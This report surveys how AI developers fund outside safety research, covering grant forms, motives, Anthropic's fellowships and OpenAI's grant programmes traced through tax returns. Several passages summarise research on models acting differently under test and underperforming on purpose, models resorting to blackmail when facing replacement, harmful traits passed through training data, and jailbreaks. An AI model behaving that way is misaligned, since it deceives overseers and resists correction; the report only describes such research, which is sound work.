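# Frontier AI developers' funding of outside safety research

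## What counts as outside safety funding

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ researchers to study how their models might cause harm. They also support outside safety research, in which people they do not employ study the same risks and ways to reduce them. These people work in universities, nonprofits and small research groups, and the support ranges from cash grants to free use of a model. Their results could delay a developer's products or embarrass it, so the terms of the funding matter as well as the amount.

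### Forms of support

Suppose a professor of computer science and two doctoral students want to know whether a developer's newest model behaves better when it detects a test than in ordinary use. If it does, the developer's own safety tests are less reliable than they seem. The project needs salaries, computing power and a way to query the model. The form of the developer's help affects how freely the professor can pursue the question and publish an unwelcome answer.

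A gift leaves the professor the most freedom. The University of Utah's guide for administrators, *Funding Determination*, defines a gift as something of value over which the donor keeps no controlling interest. The donor may name a purpose, such as research on how models behave under testing, but acquires no right to results, data or an audit, and cannot normally take the money back. The professor could change her method halfway through and publish without showing the developer a draft. The developer's remaining influence is that it can choose not to give again. The wording of a press release is not a reliable guide to the type of funding, because donors sometimes say "grant" when they mean a gift, as the University of Utah warns its staff.

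A sponsored research agreement is a contract for defined work. Under the University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO*, a sponsored project includes a detailed budget and technical reports. The university owns any inventions, and the sponsor has an option to license them. The sponsor may also ask for advance copies of papers, but the university keeps its full right to publish. At UW Oshkosh, a University of Wisconsin campus, sponsors often also request minor publication delays in these agreements, and they may withhold money until they receive the work. The professor could still report that the model behaves differently when tested, but she would have agreed on the research question with the developer at the start, and the developer might well read the paper before anyone else.

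Fellowships pay a person for a limited time, usually with some training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), the OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring by OpenAI staff. Fellows must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and they get no access to the company's internal systems. If one of the doctoral students took a place like this, her work could shift without anyone forbidding her anything, because she would have under five months and a mentor from the developer would be advising her on which questions were worth the time.

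API credits are prepaid use of a developer's models through its programming interface, which lets other software send requests to them. Credits would cut the professor's testing bill but would not pay her students' salaries. They would also work only on that company's models, so she would need other money to compare them with a rival's. Some organisations that refuse cash accept this kind of help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has taken no funding from AI companies but uses many free tokens, the units in which developers meter usage. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

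Besides free usage, model access can include unreleased models, versions without the usual safeguards, or the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The imagined project may be unable to answer its question without the reasoning text, because that may be the only place where a model reveals that it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside safety researchers to apply to use its next models before release. OpenAI offered a deeper form of access in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they may question. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued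 OpenAI.) OpenAI replied, in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under a paid evaluation contract, the developer pays for a test of its own model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. The same post reproduces contract clauses that require an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and that treat anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the published excerpt of the clause does not limit the company to those grounds. On these terms the professor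 would be a supplier, and if she found that an unreleased model behaves well only under test, she would need the developer's consent to tell the public. Apollo Research, one of the four embedded assessors, has a less restrictive agreement. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

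In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and a single administrator selects the research to support. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for one such fund, the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and said that the money would not influence the existing selection process. A researcher would apply to the institute, and the developer would have no part in choosing her, though it could still decline to contribute to the next round of funding.

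Real projects mix these forms. The professor might pay her students from a gift, run her queries on credits and sign an access agreement to see the model's reasoning. The strictest terms then govern the paper, so an unconditional gift does not help her much if the key evidence came from an unreleased model under a confidentiality clause.

### Whose money it is

News reports often credit "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" with money from different sources. The simplest source is the company's own budget, which its managers decide how to spend. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund is in this category despite its charitable name. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes it as a limited liability company that Anthropic will wholly own.

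OpenAI has a separate foundation, which holds 26 percent of the company's equity. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at around $130 billion. The foundation hires its own staff and makes its own grants, but its wealth depends on the company's value, its chair also chairs OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its programme on AI risks. The two are even harder to tell apart in older records. Observer found in tax data for 2024 that the nonprofit had paid the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for research on "superalignment", the control of AI systems more capable than people. Most readers would have assumed that the company funded this research.

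Employees are another source, since many own shares and can give them to charities they choose. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic matches employees' gifts with its own shares, so a single donation can include both personal and company money. About half the workforce takes part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. OpenAI opened a donation window for current and former staff in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

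Another group of funders is philanthropists with no stake in a developer. The largest funder usually placed in this group is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The research nonprofit Epoch AI lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving for October 2026 alone on its *Funders* page. The term "no stake" needs some care even here, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted by KSL said that the couple had moved their holding into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, but they still have a connection to the company.

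### Money that falls outside the subject

Much of the money that developers and their foundations give away does not fund research on the risks of AI models, and the biggest headline figures are the most misleading. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, writes that the foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion within a year across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reports more than $130 million in resilience grants close to completion for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models, but does not say how much goes to each. Some of this work is hard to classify. A study of whether a model could help someone build a pathogen counts as outside safety research, but developing better air filters against the same pathogen does not.

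Other kinds of funding are easier to exclude. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, which is ordinary local philanthropy. Support for general science also falls outside, including the $15 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have set aside for mathematicians who check AI-produced research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). Political donations don't count even when the cause is AI safety, so the election spending described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is excluded. Some fellowships don't count either. Anthropic is giving $150 million for one that places coaches with nonprofits to help them use AI, according to Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches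 for nonprofits*.

### Stated and suspected motives

Developers give three main reasons for supporting outsiders. The first is to get a wider range of ideas. OpenAI argues that large companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that theoretical work far from their own plans becomes especially valuable if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. The second is outside checking. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that independent assessments protect it against "self-confirmation", and made much the same case for independent evidence six months later in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The third is to train more people in the field. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* describes this as an aim of OpenAI's fellowship, and Anthropic runs a similar programme.

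Some critics suspect that developers fund outside safety research to improve their reputations. In *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Transformer expects the coming staff donations to favour groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, and doubts that much will reach groups such as PauseAI. A milder suspicion is that developers use the funding to recruit. Campus Technology notes that safety researchers are scarce and that companies compete for them. A fellowship gives a developer several months to watch possible hires at work.

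The most serious charge is that the funding gives developers influence over their critics. An online commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, so the suspicion extends well beyond the companies' own grants. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) A developer can have several of these motives at once, and they don't determine the effect of its funding. It could fund excellent work to improve its image, or give in good faith and still shift a field's focus towards its own concerns.

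### Two questions, and a difficulty with the first

The two main questions about the effects of this funding are whether it changes what outsiders study and conclude, and whether it adds to the developer's internal safety work or replaces it (substitution). Substitution occurs when spending on outsiders reduces the developer's own safety effort below what it would otherwise have been. It is hard to detect because it can happen even while a company's outside grants and internal safety team are both growing, if the team would have grown faster without the grants.

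The first question is hard to answer from survey results alone. Suppose a survey of 100 researchers finds that 32 of the 40 with developer funding (80 percent) have reached reassuring conclusions about AI models, compared with 18 of the 60 without it (30 percent). Two different histories could have produced these figures, even though they look damning.

In one history, 50 of the 100 researchers already held reassuring views. The developer gave grants to 32 of them and to 8 sceptics, and nobody changed their mind. This is selection, because the developer favoured people who already agreed with it. In the other history, only 30 of the 100 held reassuring views at first. The developer chose its 40 grantees at random, and got 12 who held those views and 28 who did not. This is influence, because 20 of the 28 adopted reassuring views after taking the money. The survey results would be the same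 in both histories, but the grants changed opinion only in the second, where they raised the number of reassured researchers from 30 to 50.

Researchers also select their funders. METR turns down developers' cash, and if the people most wary of developers tend to do the same, the gap between funded and unfunded work widens even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers may also agree with a developer before it pays them. Transformer points out that many of the groups that monitor Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with its staff. Researchers with grants can hire students and publish more, so a funder that backs only people who agree with it may still tilt the field over a decade.

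Separating the effect of a grant from differences that existed before it requires more than comparing funded and unfunded papers. A study could follow the same researchers from before their first grant to after it, or compare the winners of a grant round with applicants who narrowly missed, since those two groups should have started out much alike. The second comparison requires the list of rejected applicants, which the funder holds.

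## Programmes announced by developers other than OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's research programme comes from the developer's own announcement. An announcement shows what the company wants studied and often the most it will pay, but not how much it actually paid or whether the research was good. Those limits matter a good deal for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose programmes range from a fellowship with published pay rates to an evaluation scheme with no stated budget.

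### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic pays people from outside the company to do four months of safety research supervised by its staff. The programme began as a pilot in March 2025. In its launch post, Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work full time for six months. According to the version it posted on the forum LessWrong, each fellow would receive $2,100 a week, and the group would have a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data from human participants and other costs. The fellows were not employees. Anthropic hoped that each would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

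Anthropic has since shortened the fellowship and raised the pay. For cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week in the United States (£2,310 in Britain) and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows can use shared workspaces in Berkeley and London. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace, also manages the applications and interviews.

At these rates, a fellow on the 2026 terms would receive about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing over four months. A pilot fellow would have cost slightly less, about $115,000 in total. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows had taken part by late 2026, so the programme would have cost roughly $25 million if every fellow used the full allowance. This estimate excludes the mentors' time, which may be the scarcest resource the company provides.

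Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop a plan with the mentor, but all projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities. Subjects include supervising models that surpass people, working out what happens inside a model, and studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the fault. Fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, so other groups could repeat much of the research without Anthropic's permission.

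In a project on "subliminal learning", fellows had a model that expressed a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although none of the sequences referred to owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models came from the same base model. Another group put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, some resorted to blackmail. In a third project, fellows built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, which are programs that move digital money automatically.

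The alarming results in this list make it hard to argue that the fellowship funds only reassuring research. But Anthropic has long warned that advanced AI is dangerous, so these results suit its public position and don't prove that fellows could publish anything they liked. A fellow's paper showing that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than a rival's would be better evidence of that freedom.

One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic describes this work as a key part of the protections it used when it released models under ASL-3, one of the stricter levels in its safety policy. By this account, the company relied on an outsider's work for a release. The announcement doesn't show whether its own staff would otherwise have done the same work, which is the substitution question.

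The published success rates all come from Anthropic and have changed over time. In early 2026 the company reported that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By July, a notice at the University of Chicago gave the same figure for only one of the earlier cohorts. In late 2026 the figure was over 65 percent, and it counted fellows who had published work of any kind. Recent fellows have had less time to publish and the definition is different, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that standards fell.

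The hiring figures have a similar problem. The early 2026 advertisement put the share of fellows who received a full-time offer at over 40 percent, whereas the later figure, over 35 percent, counts those who actually joined Anthropic. The two are compatible, because some people turn offers down. Either way, more than a third of the people the programme trained went on to work for its funder. If that rate held across all 200 fellows, it would mean about 70 new safety staff, which is a large return on $25 million. (Anthropic adds that it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere.)

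The advertised criteria have also moved towards recruitment. The pilot's criteria included excitement about doing safety research full time after the fellowship. The 2026 criteria added interest in a full-time job at Anthropic. A fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to please the mentor, regardless of the formal terms on independence. People who would never work for a developer will probably not apply.

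Anthropic's fellowships now also cover work other than safety research. A notice from USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, lists five tracks for January 2027. Two are AI safety and AI security, and the others are the performance of machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. Anthropic also runs separate fellowships for scientists and for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law, who build tests and training exercises to improve Claude's reasoning. These pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. This is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the safety stipend, although the science track requires a doctorate and professional experience and the safety programme does not.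 Future counts of Anthropic fellows could easily include many people who do no safety research.

### Grants for outside evaluations

On 1 July 2024, Anthropic began offering to fund outside organisations to build tests of AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*, 2024). In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, Anthropic gave the highest priority to tests for the danger levels in its safety policy. These would check, for example, whether a model could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, do AI research by itself or deceive its users.

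Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions that would challenge even graduate students, and controlled trials with thousands of participants to measure how much a model improves people's performance. It also wanted software that would let experts build tests without writing code. Successful applicants would work with its specialists, including the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

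Not all of this was safety research. A test of whether a model can design a good experiment may reveal dangerous capabilities, but it also helps a company improve and sell the model. BigDATAwire (2024) suggested a commercial motive. Anthropic had just launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet with claims, based on its own internal tests, that it beat leading rivals, and independent benchmarks would make those claims more convincing. Anthropic's explanation was that demand for good safety tests exceeded supply. Both accounts can be true, and a test built for either purpose could be useful to other developers and governments.

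Anthropic's announcement promised "a range of funding options" but gave no budget or typical award size and named no recipients. More than two years later, web searches and a search of acknowledgements in research papers found no published award. Anthropic may have paid evaluators under confidential contracts, recipients may have published without naming the programme, or the programme may have paid for very little. There isn't enough public information to tell which of these explanations is correct.

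Anthropic does name its partners in other programmes. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) highlights 20 organisations and research groups in a scheme that gives scientists free Claude credits. The scheme supports general science rather than safety, but it shows that listing recipients is feasible.

In 2026, Anthropic offered $5 million for independent research on how AI affects the wellbeing of its users, including people who turn to a chatbot for companionship or during a mental health crisis. This counts as safety research because it concerns harm that a model may cause. Recipients must build tests that any developer can use, and they receive model access and technical help as well as cash. Grants are typically between $500,000 and $1.5 million, according to ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, so the total would fund about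 three to ten teams. Anthropic has promised not to veto or delay findings, and recipients must disclose the funding in everything they publish.

That promise removes one obvious route to influence, although the company still chooses the winners. It has also published guidance on what makes a good wellbeing test, including that tests should penalise a model for refusing harmless requests as well as for complying with harmful ones. This is sensible, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score, but it also builds the funder's idea of good behaviour into the measure. Applications closed on 21 September 2026, and the company planned to tell applicants by 5 October whether to submit full proposals, so there has been little time for results.

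### The $200 million for economic research

Anthropic's largest announced research programme is on the effects of AI on jobs and the economy rather than the safety of models. Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to it in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The money is for trials and evaluations of public policies that might help people whose work AI disrupts. The commitment is 40 times the size of the wellbeing programme and about eight times the estimated cost of the safety fellowships to date.

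Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the new fund as a development of an economics programme that started a year earlier. According to Anthropic, that programme offered quick grants of up to $50,000 for empirical research. ABC News found "scant details" about the larger commitment on the day of the launch. Six weeks later, Anthropic published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which sets out five priorities, including the effect of AI on workers within firms and ways to help people through changes of job.

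This research could be valuable, and few universities could pay for a large trial of retraining or income support from an ordinary grant. But the research is about how society should adjust to powerful AI, on the assumption that it will spread. A study of retraining is very unlikely to lead a developer to delay a release, while a study of whether a model deceives its testers might. Including the $200 million in a total for "AI safety" would therefore badly overstate how much outside scrutiny the company pays for.

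The planned Public Benefit Fund may widen this gap. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. The fund is for new kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. It would start with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approve, and the board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. Outside safety groups might still receive money from the fund. Anthropic has not yet disclosed eligibility rules or a payment timetable, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

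### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab

Larger technology companies have supported many kinds of academic research, which makes their safety funding harder to isolate. Google and its DeepMind unit run student researcher and fellowship programmes that place people on research teams for several months, according to Campus Technology. Safety is one subject among many, and the companies do not always label it. A student who joins a Google team is also closer to a temporary employee than to an outside researcher, so even a safety project there might not count as outside work.

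Microsoft and Meta fund academic partnerships, grants and residencies, often for work on "responsible AI" and reliability. Those labels can cover research on catastrophic misuse as well as bias or ordinary software faults. Campus Technology does not report how much funding any of the three companies provides or what share goes to safety, so its account cannot be used to estimate either. It does not discuss Amazon, xAI or the Chinese developers, but this is not evidence that they lack programmes.

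Two 2025 papers acknowledge support from Microsoft's Accelerate Foundation Models Research scheme. *YourBench*, a paper on building custom tests for AI models, describes the support as access to leading models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and credits to pay for using it. The same researchers also used Anthropic credits. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* lists the Microsoft scheme alongside research access from OpenAI, a scholarship with philanthropic funding, and Spanish and European public money.

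Acknowledgements show that support reached a particular project, which announcements generally don't, but they seldom give its value and they miss any project that never produced a paper. Both papers are about testing AI models in general. Better tests help product teams as well as safety researchers, so it is unclear how much of even these two awards to count as safety funding.

*General Scales* also thanks Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for access to their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Researchers who have the weights can run a model on their own computers and examine its internal workings. A developer that publishes weights openly supports safety research without choosing who does it, but people who want to misuse the model can also download them.

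Thinking Machines Lab is a newer developer with open-weight models called Inkling. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to people who study the safety of open-weight models. One suggested project is to train a model further so that it gets better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. The list of topics is deliberately incomplete, and researchers can propose their own.

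The amounts in the table cannot be added because some are rates per person, some are limits per project and some are totals. "Not reported" means the detail is not in Campus Technology or the two papers, though the companies may publish it themselves.

| Developer | Programme | Form | Stated amount | Date | Recipients published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fellows Program | Fellowship | $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, per fellow | Since March 2025 | Partly, through fellows' papers |
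| Anthropic | Third-party evaluations | Project funding | None | July 2024 | None found |
| Anthropic | Wellbeing research | Grants, model access and technical help | $5 million in total | 2026 | Not at launch |
| Anthropic | Economic Futures Research Fund (not model safety) | Research funding | $200 million in total | June 2026 | Not at launch |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Safety Research Grants | Tinker credits | Up to $50,000 per grant | August 2026 | Not at launch |
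| Microsoft | Accelerate Foundation Models Research (safety share unknown) | Model access and Azure credits | Not reported | Active by 2025 | Some, through acknowledgements |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Student and fellowship programmes (safety share unknown) | Placements on research teams | Not reported | Active in 2026 | Not reported |
| Meta | Academic programmes (safety share unknown) | Partnerships, grants and residencies | Not reported | Active in 2026 | Not reported |

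## OpenAI's grant programmes since 2023 and what came of them

Between 2023 and September 2026, OpenAI announced seven programmes to pay outsiders for research on AI and its effects. Some of the money came from OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which has to list its larger American grants in a public tax return. Outsiders can therefore compare part of what OpenAI promised with what it paid, which makes its programmes easier to check than Anthropic's.

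| Programme | Announced | Awarded | Recipients named? | Results published? | Renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | $1 million | $748,000 to $1.18 million | Yes | Yes, in summaries by OpenAI | No grants under this name in the 2024 tax return |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program (2023) | $1 million | No grants under this name in the tax returns | Not in the tax returns | No full list found | Apparently still open |
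| Superalignment Fast Grants (December 2023) | $10 million | $4.9 million in the tax returns | Partly | No full list found | Not under this name |
| Mental health grants (December 2025) | Up to $2 million | Not stated | No | No list found | OpenAI was considering it |
| Safety Fellowship (April 2026) | No total given | Not stated | Not in the announcement | Due by February 2027 | Too early |
| Policy research projects (August 2026) | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits | 14 projects | Several, in press reports | Due in 2027 | Too early |
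| Teen development grants (September 2026) | $5 million | Not known | No list found | Reports due from 2027 | Too early |

The nonprofit's tax returns do not list grants or credits that the company provided directly. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 reports that OpenAI as a whole gave more than $15 million in grants and API credits, but the nonprofit's own grants came to only $2.6 million. The other $12 million or more must have been company money or free use of models, and the return gives no breakdown. An award missing from the returns may therefore still have reached the researcher.

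### The two programmes of mid-2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. It has the best record of the seven programmes. The 2023 return lists seven American organisations that received between $100,000 and $110,000 each under this or a similar label, $748,000 in all. They included Harvard and the universities of Washington, Michigan and Illinois. The Institute for Meaning Alignment, a small nonprofit, received $104,000 for "democratic fine-tuning" (fine-tuning is extra training that changes how a model behaves).

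The nonprofit also sent $326,046 to Europe and East Asia. It described its foreign grants as support for the same experiments, but it labelled most of them "AI research", and the public copy of the return omits the recipients' names. With these grants and one of $106,000 to an individual in the United States, the total is $1.18 million. OpenAI therefore paid at least three quarters of what it had promised, and possibly somewhat more than the full amount. In January 2024 OpenAI named the ten teams and published summaries of their work. The nonprofit reported no grants under these labels for 2024, so it probably did not pay for a second round.

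The Cybersecurity Grant Program, announced a week after Democratic Inputs with a budget of $1 million, is much harder to trace. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 return contains a grant labelled as cybersecurity, most likely because OpenAI gave API credits or paid from the company's budget. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a website that helps nonprofits find funders, lists the programme as open, with no fixed deadline and a ban on projects about attacking computer systems. This is weak evidence that the programme is still running, since Kindora compiles its listings from public sources and gets some dates wrong. Some of the work would also fall outside the subject of this report, because a tool that uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software makes computers safer without reducing the risks of the AI model itself.

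OpenAI has also funded safety research outside its announced programmes. It gave the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, $333,333 in 2023 and the same amount in 2024 for "research to ensure AI safety". It also gave Duke University $333,333 in 2023 for research on AI and morality. Each payment is a third of $1 million, so these were probably instalments of larger commitments.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

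In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million for research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Developers train today's models partly by having people judge their answers. OpenAI argued in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that this may stop working. If a far more capable model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run.

OpenAI named three main lines of research. One was "weak-to-strong generalisation", the study of whether a strong model with a less capable supervisor learns what the supervisor intended or learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Another was interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings and might one day make a lie detector for AI possible. The third was "scalable oversight", in which people would use AI systems to help them check the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also invited proposals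 on other topics, including honesty and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply to OpenAI for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI particularly wanted people who had never worked on it. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

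A University of Virginia news release reported 50 awards from 2,700 proposals, an acceptance rate of about 1.9 percent. The University of Oxford, another winner, also put the rate below 2 percent, in its Department of Engineering Science's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If OpenAI awarded the whole $10 million, the mean grant was $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range.

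#### Who received the money

About half of the $10 million appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The nonprofit listed 14 "superalignment research grants" to 13 American institutions, worth $4,927,000. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, received $950,000 each, together 39 percent of the total. Stanford received $524,000, Harvard $518,000 and Princeton $420,000. The other nine grants ranged from $102,000 to $250,000. All the recipients were universities or academic institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for building AI models that anyone can download.

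These 14 grants average about $352,000, well above the implied mean for the whole programme. If OpenAI made 50 awards totalling $10 million, the other 36 shared about $5.1 million, an average of $141,000 each. That is close to the value of a student fellowship, so many of the missing awards may have gone to graduate students. If OpenAI spent less than the full $10 million, the missing awards were smaller or fewer.

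The missing awards must have come from another source or in another year. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or to foreign organisations in 2024, so it cannot have paid Oxford's award that year. The company could have paid, as could Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whom OpenAI named as its partner in the programme.

#### How much came from Eric Schmidt

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much Schmidt was contributing. A claim circulated online at the time that he provided at least half of the money. The nonprofit's tax returns are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. The nonprofit received $1,611 in contributions in 2022, $5,023,159 in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024. The increase in 2023, the year of the announcement, was almost exactly half of $10 million, but the public copy of that year's return withholds the donor's name.

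If Schmidt was the unnamed donor, his gift would have covered all of the $4.9 million in superalignment grants that the nonprofit made the following year, and OpenAI's own share would be the part with no public record. The nonprofit also had about $19 million in net assets before the gift, so it could have paid for the grants without him. Still, it would be a mistake to count the full $10 million as a developer's spending on outside research. If Schmidt was the donor and OpenAI spent everything it announced, a safer estimate of OpenAI's share is up to about $5 million.

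#### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, about five months after announcing the grants. Oxford announced its award on 13 November 2024 and described the research as work that the money would fund in the future, which suggests OpenAI kept at least one commitment after the team had gone. The 2024 tax return gives the amount of each grant but not the date OpenAI paid it.

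There is little sign that the nonprofit made further payments in 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share* (2026). In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 local charities, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That leaves roughly half a million dollars for everything else, including any superalignment grants. The true remainder could be larger, because the figures are rounded and the nonprofit may have counted some of the charity grants in a later year, but it was probably too small for a second round on the scale of the first.

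OpenAI's nonprofit reported the Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon grants in its return for 2024. Kindora dates both to 2025, which could mislead a reader into thinking that OpenAI was still making large superalignment awards a year after it dissolved the team.

Very little public evidence shows whether OpenAI's staff stayed in touch with the grantees. Oxford named its own supervisors but no contact at OpenAI. A researcher with a gift might not need a contact, but a grantee who had hoped for technical advice, or for OpenAI to use the results, would have lost the people most likely to provide either. OpenAI's clearest later support for alignment research was its $7.5 million for the UK government's Alignment Project.

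#### From awards to papers

The awards are difficult to connect to published research because the nonprofit's return lists each institution but not the researcher. Many people at Berkeley study AI safety, so a Berkeley paper on interpretability could have been funded by the $950,000 grant or by another source. Only an acknowledgement in the paper or a statement by the researcher would show which.

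Oxford's award was for the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, supervised by Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt. Venhoff planned to study the internal reasoning of language models, and his own research agenda formed the core of the proposal. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the work, although he chose a subject on OpenAI's list and might have written a different proposal for a different funder. Oxford published its account of the award before the research was done, so it can't show what the grant produced.

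Grantees' pages are reliable evidence that an award existed. A university has little reason to invent one, and its page may identify the people and the project, which the tax return does not. Such pages are much less useful for judging a whole programme. Universities have press offices to publicise competitive awards, while a student or an independent researcher may never post anything. Few institutions update an old announcement to say that a project failed or that the funder stopped responding. The tax return and Oxford's page together account for only 15 of the reported 50 awards.

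Suppose that 20 of the 50 winners had announced their grants, and that 15 of those 20 later thanked OpenAI in a published paper. That is 75 percent of the winners who announced, but the rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, because the other 30 might all have published or none of them might have. Even a complete count would not show how many of the papers would have appeared without OpenAI's money. Comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed could show that, and the more than 2,600 rejected applications should include plenty of near misses.

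### Programmes since December 2025

OpenAI's next call for research proposals, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), was about harm to users. OpenAI offered up to $2 million and gave applicants less than three weeks to respond. It wanted practical products, such as datasets and tests, or studies that would help its own safety work. It suggested, for example, collecting the slang people use when they discuss mental health, because automated filters may not recognise it.

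OpenAI received more than 1,000 proposals. In January 2026, it reported that it had notified the successful applicants, but it did not publish their names, the number of grants or the total awarded. It had promised up to $2 million, so it could have spent much less. OpenAI also wrote that it was looking for ways to expand the programme. Eight months later it offered money for research on teenagers, which may have been that expansion, though OpenAI did not present it as a continuation.

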